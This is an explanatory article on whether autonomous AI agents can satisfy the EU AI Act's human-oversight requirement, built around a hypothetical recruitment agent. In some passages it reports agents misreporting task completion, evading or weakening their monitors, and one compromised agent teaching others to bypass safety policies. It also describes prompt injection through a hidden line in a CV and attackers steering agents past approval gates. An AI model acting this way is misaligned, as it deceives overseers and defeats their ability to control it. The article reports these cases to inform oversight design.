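# Can autonomous multi-step AI agents satisfy the EU AI Act's human-oversight requirement?

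## What does Article 14 require, and which AI agents does it cover?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, places strict requirements on high-risk systems, and imposes little or nothing on the rest. Article 14 sets out one of the strict requirements, human oversight, which obliges the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them while they run. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before companies sold AI agents built on large language models, and none of its articles deals specifically with agents.

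An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, without a person directing each step. An action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as sending an email or updating a record. Older systems mostly give one output and stop. A credit-scoring program, for instance, returns a number, and nothing happens to the applicant until a loan officer reads it and decides. An agent can make the decision and carry it out itself, and one action often sets up the next, so an early mistake can affect later actions.

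For example, suppose an employer gives 1,000 job applications to an agent, which screens them, ranks the candidates, books interviews with those at the top and sends 900 rejections. The rejections may well reach applicants before anyone at the company has read their applications.

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in a professional activity. In the example, the software company that sells the agent is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter whom the employer puts in charge of the agent is the overseer. An employer that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

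### The text of Article 14

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". This wording comes from the consolidated version of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows no changes to the article since 2024.

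Article 14 imposes a design duty, so a provider can breach it by selling an agent that nobody could oversee, even if no harm follows. The overseers must be natural persons, which rules out handing the whole task to a second AI system. The duty concerns oversight while the agent is in use, and other articles cover testing before release. What the duty requires depends mostly on the word "effectively", which the Act does not define.

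Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements" in the same section of the Act, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for use, accuracy and cybersecurity. For example, the provider of the recruitment agent may have tested its rankings for bias against women and removed what it found, but the agent may still mark down people with gaps in their careers. Good test results reduce the remaining risk, and therefore the amount of oversight needed, but they do not replace oversight.

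Article 14(3) comes closest to a rule about agents, requiring oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". On its natural reading, an agent that sends rejections unprompted needs stronger measures than one that drafts them and waits for approval. But autonomy also makes an agent hard to oversee, and much of the dispute about agents starts from this conflict. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, "when technically feasible", identify suitable measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

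Article 14(4) turns from the system to the person. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes;
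- (c) to interpret the system's output correctly;
- (d) to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

A fifth paragraph adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification.

The five abilities fit a system with a single output well, and point (b) specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for a human decision. They fit an agent less well, because its output may be an action that has already taken effect. The Act's definition of an AI system lists decisions among the possible outputs, so an agent's action plausibly counts as one. A recruiter can disregard a ranking on a screen, but a rejection email has already reached the applicant. "Reverse"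 is then the only verb in point (d) that is of any use, and a second email does not fully undo the first.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives providers some flexibility. A provider could argue, for instance, that an agent's calendar entries need no elaborate interpretation tools. But the phrase applies to the five abilities, and Article 14(1) contains nothing like it. On the plain wording, a provider may scale down an ability where it would add little, but must still deliver a system that people can effectively oversee.

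Melanie Fink, a legal scholar, gives three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment. Authority clearly corresponds to the powers in points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), and comprehension to points (a) and (c). Environment is harder to place. Point (b) touches on it, but how much people rely on a machine depends a good deal on their workload, their deadlines and what their employer rewards, none of which a provider controls. A recruiter who can cancel any rejection and knows exactly how the ranking works still can't oversee it effectively if she has only ten minutes to review 900 letters.

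### Which agents are high-risk

These requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. There is seldom any doubt that an agent is an AI system. According to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, agents are not a separate legal category, and the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". A general-purpose model is one that can serve many different tasks, like the large language models behind chatbots. An agent typically combines such a model with some form of interface, which makes it a system. The Commission says only "typically" because people use the word "agent" for several kinds of thing.

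On the same page, the Commission calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary at this stage". Its AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, is following developments and may develop strategies for the risks if needed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, met on 16 November 2026 and discussed agents as one possible subject for its advice. In effect, the Commission holds that the rules apply to agents but has so far left open how Article 14 applies to a long run of actions.

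Many agents never reach that question. Most AI systems pose limited or no risk, in the view the Commission takes in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, and Article 6 opens only two routes into the high-risk class. One runs through products: the system is a safety component of a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a safety assessment by a third party. The other runs through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

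1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

An agent that repairs software or plans business trips will usually fall outside both high-risk categories, so Article 14 will not apply to it. Autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but does not make a system high-risk. The agent must still comply with the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and, since August 2026, with its transparency rules if it interacts with people or generates content.

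Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which is hard to pin down for a general-purpose agent. The European Commission addressed this problem in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The consultation was due to run until 23 July, ahead of formal adoption, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, gave the end of the year as the target for the final version. The guidelines appear to have still been a draft in late November, since Uuk's round-up of 24 November mentions no adoption. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably rely on it.

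The general part of the European Commission's draft starts from the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a provider describes its system as "broadly applicable" to all kinds of tasks and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses in everything it publishes about the system, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use.

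This matters a lot for agents, which companies often market as able to do almost anything. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, calls the rule "a very significant expansion of the scope of the high-risk requirements", one that could bring in both providers and deployers of agentic systems. DLA Piper (2026), another firm, argues instead that whoever uses a multi-purpose tool determines its specific use, and so defines its intended purpose. If that use is high-risk, the user may take on a provider's obligations under Article 25.

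An employer might use a general-purpose agent to rank job candidates when its maker has said nothing about hiring. Under DLA Piper's argument, the high-risk purpose originates with the employer. Under the Commission's, the maker was already the provider of a high-risk system on the day of sale. The Commission's view is closer to the definition, which refers to the use "intended by the provider". Article 25 would still apply under that view if the maker had clearly and consistently excluded hiring and the employer used the agent for it anyway, because a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

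In the part of the draft on Annex III, the European Commission reasons that keeping a person in the loop cannot change a system's purpose and therefore "has no effect on the classification" of the system as high-risk. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight to argue that its system is not high-risk.

The way people work with a system within Annex III can indirectly help to show that it qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3). The system must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a finished human activity, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or prepare for an assessment. The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly, and none applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes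 personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics.

A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting an agent into parts that seem harmless. Where several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system. This expressly includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption within such a combination. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, welcomes this approach for preventing "artificial segmentation".

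Paragraph 90 excludes every component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems" from the exemptions. Read alone, it would cover even agents with no high-risk purpose. However, it refers to paragraph 72, which concerns something else, and the Commission evidently means paragraph 75, which contains the limit to high-risk purposes. Functions are not covered if they are genuinely separable, run independently and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose.

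The recruitment agent is easy to classify because point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates, which is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings remain a primary input to their decision. A tool that only schedules interviews or only acknowledges receipt of applications is exempt.

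Article 14 would thus not cover an interview calendar that the employer used on its own, but it would cover the same calendar inside an agent that has just chosen whom to interview. The agent would also fail the exemptions because it profiles people when it predicts from their CVs how well they suit a job. Article 14 therefore applies to the whole chain, and a provider that enables the overseer to examine the ranking, but not the bookings or the 900 emails, has dealt with only part of the system.

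### When the duties begin

None of these duties binds providers or deployers yet. The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but a 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. No court or authority has therefore had occasion to apply Article 14 to an agent, so every interpretation of it is still a prediction.

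Some agents may be exempt for longer, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is uncertain how much this exemption would help an agent, since providers often replace the underlying models, and a new model may well count as a significant change. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

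## Is it enough for a person to approve the agent's actions?

The simplest way to put a person in charge of an agent is an approval gate, where the agent must wait for someone's consent before it acts. If every rejection email needs approval, the recruiter can catch a mistake before it reaches the applicant. But the Act explicitly requires this kind of approval in only one place, and people who approve many requests in a row tend to let bad ones through.

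### Does the Act require approval before action?

Only Article 14(5) of the Act requires people to confirm a system's output before the deployer acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick people out of a crowd by comparing their faces with a database. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the deployer may not act or decide on the basis of a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the exception could exempt a large share of the systems that the rule would otherwise cover.

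Article 14(5) explicitly requires prior approval for one kind of system and introduces that duty with the words "in addition", which suggests that the ordinary measures in Article 14 do not already include it. The inference is good but not conclusive. Even if every high-risk system needed a person's consent before acting, paragraph 5 would still add the requirement of a second person.

Even if the inference holds, it shows only that Article 14 does not require prior approval for every high-risk system. A particular agent may still need it. Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. If a person can prevent a serious harm only by seeing the action beforehand, a provider that omits the approval step has not met that requirement. An approval step that nobody has time to use properly does not meet it either.

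*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for providers, proposes using residual risk, the risk that remains after the provider's other safeguards, to decide which agents need prior approval. Under this proposal, if that risk is acceptable without prior approval, a person may review the action afterwards or watch while the agent runs. If the action is irreversible, or affects fundamental rights so much that the remaining risk is unacceptable, a person must be able to step in before it happens. The guide's examples of irreversible actions are sending emails to third parties, making financial transactions, changing live databases and releasing code to live systems. It calls the duty "absolute" for biometric identification, which overlooks the exception in Article 14(5).

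This reading fits the text well, since Article 14(2) and (3) already tie oversight to the remaining risks and the agent's autonomy. But the provider carries out the risk assessment, so it would largely decide whether its own product's actions need human approval. An assessment made before sale also deals with types of action, while the danger often lies in a particular case. Nannini and colleagues accept this second objection and want the level of oversight set for each action as it comes up. For instance, a credit application close to the pass mark should go to a person even if most applications need not. They add that no existing software for controlling agents sets oversight this way.

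On this reading, the recruitment agent's interview bookings and rejections need different oversight. The employer can cancel a wrong booking, so a later check may well be enough. A rejection is harder to put right, although the employer can reopen the application if somebody notices the mistake while the job is still vacant. An applicant whom the agent marked down for a career gap has little chance of finding out why she was rejected, so few such mistakes would come to light by themselves, which is a strong reason to require a person's approval before the agent sends a rejection.

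### How long the reviews take

Suppose the agent takes four actions for each of the 1,000 applicants: it records a score, changes the applicant's status, updates the shortlist and sends a message. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds approving each action would need about 33 hours for all 4,000, which is most of a working week. Most of those approvals would be pointless, since a score in a database harms nobody until someone acts on it.

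Requiring approval only for the 900 rejections would remove more than three quarters of the approval gates but save the employer only about three hours. To judge a rejection, a recruiter needs to open the CV and compare it with the job description, rather than glance at a database entry. At two minutes each, which isn't generous, the 900 reviews would still take 30 hours.

More careful oversight takes more time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for those institutions, recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Two people independently reading 900 rejections would need 60 hours between them.

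Sampling takes far less time. At the EDPS's example rate of 10%, the recruiter reads 90 rejections in three hours. However, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an earlier EDPS study, raises two objections: samplers review decisions that have already taken effect, and people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody sees. The employer could meet the first objection by holding all 900 emails until the recruiter has read the 90. The second would remain, because 810 applicants would still get no individual review.

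The time needed for review also puts pressure on the employer, who presumably bought the agent to save this work. If the recruiter spends ten seconds on each letter, the job takes two and a half hours, and every rejection will be recorded as approved by a person.

### Designs that reduce the load

Several designs aim to focus the reviewer's time on the actions that matter most. The most common is to require approval only for risky actions, which requires some test of risk. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) has adopted a rough test called the "rule of 2". As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, an agent should have human oversight if it does all three of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects individuals.

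The idea comes from computer security. Simon Willison, a software developer, used the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a rule for designers. It illustrated the danger with an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies.

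The recruitment agent also has all three properties, since it reads CVs from strangers, holds personal data and sends rejections. An applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the agent to rank them first. Under the rule, the agent therefore needs human oversight, though not necessarily an approval gate, unless the designer removes one of the three properties.

The rule of 2 is data protection guidance, however, and has no authority on Article 14. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) addresses organisations that use agents to process personal data. These organisations are also subject to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a law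 firm's summary, the AEPD considers that an agent's action may fall under Article 22 depending on its effects and on how meaningful the human intervention was. An employer whose recruiter approves rejections without reading them may therefore have a problem under both the AI Act and the GDPR.

Another design shortens the wait at each approval gate. Nannini and colleagues want the software to trace which of the agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval, pause only those, and let the rest go ahead. Once the person has decided, the software would check the paused actions again before releasing them. They argue that a gate which stops the whole agent becomes a bottleneck, and that organisations respond by cutting oversight.

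This would save the agent's time but not the recruiter's, since she still has to read every rejection. It also works less well when candidates compete for the same places. If the recruiter overturns a rejection and adds that applicant to the 100 to interview, someone else has to drop out, and the agent may already have invited that person. The invitation doesn't directly use any data from the held rejection, so software that checks only for direct dependencies would have allowed it.

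The most ambitious proposal is to judge the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) observe that two harmless steps can add up to a violation. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to email an outside address, but if it reads the database and then sends the email, it may be leaking the data. A reviewer who sees only the email has no way to know that the agent read the database first.

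They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the next action breaks a rule. A is the agent's identity and registered purpose, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is what the organisation knows about its other agents. A separate program, outside the agent, evaluates every policy before the action happens and combines the results:

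v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.5, v is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. Depending on the score, the program allows the action, blocks it, or pauses the agent, for example to ask a person. For the recruitment agent, a policy could compare the percentage of people with career gaps among those rejected so far and among all applicants, and alert the recruiter when the two differ. She would be unlikely to spot that pattern by reading letters one at a time.

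The proposal could stop a harmless action because low scores accumulate. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64. One of the sample policies flags an external action if no human approval appears anywhere earlier in the path. Read literally, this policy would let a single approval at the start cover all 900 emails, so a provider would have to tie each approval to a specific action. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated the scores against real violations. Kaptein and Khan also have an interest in the idea because they are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company developing the software they use as an illustration.

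### Do approvers really check?

All of these designs still rely on a person to look at the request and think about it. The largest body of data on whether people do so comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve requests without thinking, because most requests are probably harmless.

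Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more others.

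Anthropic now uses an automated classifier by default in place of most permission requests. It blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands.

These are a developer's figures about its own product, and they support a change the developer wanted to make. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, so they had less at stake than an engineer at work or a recruiter who must answer for her choices. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% happened within the same study, and the lack of personal stakes does not obviously explain it. Even if the classifier is better at catching dangerous commands, it can't replace the human overseer under Article 14. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

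The evidence from hiring itself is more complicated. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

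Some of the professionals decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues report that overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

With only two candidates in each pair, choosing at random would agree with the AI half the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the biased AI still changed the outcome, as professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against them. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination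 and may even perpetuate it.

The experiment tested advice rather than approval, so participants had to choose one of two people themselves. A recruiter who approves an agent's choice only has to click on it, which probably makes agreement easier. The experiment still shows that an overseer can fail in two ways. She can accept a bad proposal, which is the only failure Article 14(4)(b) mentions, or overrule a good one to suit her own preferences.

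In other studies, people followed the AI's recommendations more closely. HRD's trade-press report *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without help and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, both beginners and experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate.

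The EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. High agreement could mean that the system is usually right, as the EDPS partly concedes. Neither the 95% nor Anthropic's 97% can establish how well people review, because that requires knowing which proposals were wrong, as in the radiology study and Anthropic's experiment.

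### Can fewer, better-informed gates work?

Critics conclude from such evidence that approval gates become rubber stamps. In *Better together*, a legal analysis of Article 14, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) list the usual objections to human review: overseers rely too much on the system, have too little time, and know too little to challenge it. Kaptein and colleagues add that an attacker can lead an agent to the gate through a series of innocent-looking steps, so that the last request seems fine. In their view, sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". But the letter of Article 14 itself requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which a provider would struggle to show if its gate predictably produced approvals without review.

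Kaptein and colleagues reply that approval can still work if the system asks rarely and with good reason, and shows the reviewer what led up to the request. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. People evidently engage with a proposal when it is large enough to have an opinion about, although they may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they spotted a danger.

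The experimental results suggest that fewer approval requests would help but would not be enough. Testers caught more of the dangerous commands early in a session, but still only about one in six. More information would not necessarily solve the problem either. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some with the help of an AI. When the AI's advice was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. A short explanation beside the "approve" button of why the agent rejected an applicant could have the same effect on a recruiter.

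Review may work better if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the agent's decision. The EDPS notes that some radiologists record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A recruiter could likewise read the CV and mark it "interview" or "reject" before the agent's decision appears, at least for a sample of the applications. This would take her longer, but when she agreed with the agent, her agreement would reflect her own judgement.

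The EDPS checklist adds conditions on the reviewers' work: a maximum workload for each shift, realistic time for each review, no other tasks at the same time, and the authority to halt the system without fear of reprisal. In Poland, advisers at public job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The participants Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

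The deployer mostly sets these conditions, and Corrêa and colleagues list the Act's lack of provisions on the organisational side of oversight as one of its gaps. But the provider designs the approval step. It can record how long each review takes, refuse bulk approvals, and specify in the instructions how many reviews one person can reasonably handle in a day.

It can also test the reviewer. Airport scanners already do this by projecting images of fictional weapons into luggage at unpredictable moments and telling the operator immediately whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends planting similar errors in automated decisions, as long as they don't harm the operator's performance or anyone else. The recruitment agent's provider could add invented applications to the queue, each from an obviously qualified candidate marked as rejected by the agent, and count how many of these rejections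 the recruiter overturns. The count would be direct evidence of whether the approval gate works, which a record of 900 approvals is not. The test would also fit the EDPS's working definition of effective oversight, involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", though the EDPS does not present this as an interpretation of the law.

Good reviewers do not make up for a bad agent. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the underlying risks. But reviewers lose vigilance when errors are rare, so even a reliable agent's actions are hard to review well. Planted errors help keep the recruiter alert when the agent makes few mistakes of its own. If she keeps finding genuine errors, the employer should stop using the agent until the provider has fixed it, rather than hire a second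 recruiter.

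## Can people monitor and stop an agent that acts faster than they can follow?

An employer can have a recruiter watch the agent as it runs rather than approve every rejection. She then relies on three of the abilities in Article 14(4): to monitor the agent and detect anomalies (point (a)), to disregard, override or reverse its output (point (d)), and to halt it in a safe state (point (e)).

Suppose the agent sends two rejection emails a second, and the recruiter notices a problem and presses the stop button after five minutes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, gives a halt time of 35 seconds for models in the company's research systems. If the recruitment agent takes as long to stop, it will have sent 2 × (300 + 35) = 670 of the 900 emails. The employer cannot recall those emails, although it can reverse the decisions in them.

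Of those 670 emails, the agent sent 600 before the recruiter pressed the button and 70 afterwards. An instant stop would have prevented the 70, whereas noticing the problem a minute earlier would have prevented 120. Pressing the button after seven and a half minutes would have prevented none, because the agent would already have sent all 900.

### Does Article 14 assume too much?

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is hard to establish over agents. They say it "(naively)" assumes that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time, and that stopping the agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

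Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseers struggle to follow agents because agents work at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes together with other agents, and because people have a limited understanding of how agents reason. A provider that builds its agent on another company's model may not be able to help much, because it needs detailed information about that model, and they think the Act doesn't require model makers to disclose enough.

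A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone has foreseen and specified those events, which is often impossible for an agent that meets new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has done something irreversible.

### Monitoring the agent's behaviour

Point (a), as published by the European Commission, requires that the overseer be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation. "Operation" covers every step, so a provider cannot limit monitoring to the final shortlist. But point (a) does not require the overseer to watch each step as it happens.

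AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, takes a similar view in its non-binding guide to Article 14. It says that letting people intervene in every decision cycle is often "not possible or desirable", and that they can instead monitor the system's operation and decide when to use it. It adds that the less oversight people can exercise, the stricter the checks and governance must be, and that a person must be present at some point in the process.

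The recruiter therefore needs a warning that reaches her before most of the harm occurs, but she does not have to read 120 letters a minute. These warnings usually come from logs and dashboards, which can mislead her.

An agent may report that it has completed a task when the state of the underlying system shows that it hasn't, as happened in tests by Shapira and colleagues that Nannini and colleagues cite. If the recruitment agent's dashboard only repeats what the agent reports, it may show 100 interviews booked when the calendar holds 60. The provider can avoid this by taking the figures directly from the calendar and the mail server. Research that Nannini and colleagues review found that some agents have also evaded or weakened the monitoring applied to them, which is another reason to keep the records where the agent cannot change them.

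Other harms don't appear in any single record. Suppose the agent rejects everyone with a career gap. Because it rejects 90% of all applicants, even ten such rejections would look normal. If gaps made no difference, it would still have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of rejecting all of the first 20 applicants with gaps. That chance falls below 5% only at 29 applicants. If one applicant in ten has a gap, the agent will have handled about 290 people by then. It will have been sending rejections for more than two minutes before even a monitor with access to every record has good grounds for an alarm.

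Having the agent rank all 1,000 applicants before it sends anything can shorten this wait, which a faster monitor cannot do. Software can then compare applicants with and without gaps across the whole ranking, and the recruiter can review the result before the first email goes out.

Monitoring gets harder when several agents pass work to one another. The recruitment agent might ask another company's agent to check qualifications, and that agent might consult a third. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Mila research institute, that no single provider then sees the whole interaction. Article 72(2) of the Act requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but the Act has no mechanism for them to combine their findings.

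Even with complete logs, people may not be able to tell what went wrong. Nugteren cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which the best AI tools identified the agent responsible for a failure in only 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15–30% of them as uncertain. AI tools may well have improved since, but a recruiter with five minutes is in a much worse position than those experts to find the error.

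Agents can also learn bad practices from each other. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, one compromised agent used ordinary messages to teach others to bypass safety policies. An overseer watching only one agent would see its behaviour change but not why. Nugteren proposes that agents carry verifiable identifiers and that providers keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct who did what. These measures would help investigators after an incident more than they would help the recruiter during one.

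### Reversing what the agent has done

Point (d) concerns the system's "output", which for an agent could mean each action or the final result. If it meant only the final result, the provider could comply by letting the recruiter edit the shortlist after 900 rejections had gone out. If it meant each action, the provider would need an undo function for all 4,000 actions, most of them harmless by themselves.

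The Commission's draft guidelines on classification suggest a more workable unit. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission asks whether the "joint outputs" of combined systems materially influence an individual decision. The guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, so they don't settle what point (d) means. But the same unit makes sense there, because Article 14 exists to protect people from risks to their health, safety and rights. The overseer's power to decide "in any particular situation" also fits a case-by-case reading. The output would then be the decision about one applicant, together with the actions that carry it out.

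To reverse the 670 rejections, the employer must restore the applicants' previous statuses, return them to the ranking and write to them again. Software can restore the statuses in seconds if it has kept the old ones, but the recruiter would need more than 22 hours to read the applications properly, at two minutes each. By then some applicants may have accepted other jobs.

Full reversal is sometimes impossible, as Gardhouse and colleagues say, but whether an action can be reversed often depends on how the provider designs the system. If each rejection waits in an outbox for an hour, a recruiter who notices the problem after five minutes can delete all 670 before anyone receives one. The delay hardly affects the employer. An agent that balances a power grid cannot wait an hour, so this solution only works for some uses.

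### Stopping in a safe state

The objection that someone must foresee the triggers applies to automatic kill switches, but not to the stop button in point (e), which a person can press for any reason, including a problem nobody foresaw. She has to notice the problem first, however, and at two emails a second she depends on alarms to do so. Whoever designs those alarms must still foresee what they should detect.

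Stopping the model itself is feasible, at least for a company that runs its own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". If this system goes down, the models' output also stops. The system covers OpenAI's research workloads, not customers' agents. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not researchers have built a stop function into their programs.

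The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop the agent, and reaching that decision can take much longer. In a September 2026 incident that 日本時事新聞 also reports, OpenAI's monitors detected an agent's unwanted behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours. The recruitment agent could send all its rejections in half of those first 15 minutes.

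Point (e) requires that the system can be halted, and halting the model doesn't necessarily do that. If the agent has already passed 200 emails to a mail server, they will still go out after the model stops. The agent may also stop halfway through processing an applicant, leaving that person marked as rejected but never sent a letter. A safe state for this agent might mean that no more messages go out, nobody's status changes, and the recruiter has a list of what the agent finished and what it left half-done. The provider has to define that state before it sells the system.

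Stopping some systems is dangerous. A smart insulin pump, one of AESIA's examples, could harm the patient if it stopped. When agents from several companies work together, the recruiter may be able to stop only her employer's agent and cut its connection to the others. The provider must then make sure that the unfinished requests do no harm.

### What does "appropriate and proportionate" excuse?

The overseer must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider does not have to explain every step in real time or offer an undo function for every score. This answers part of the criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues.

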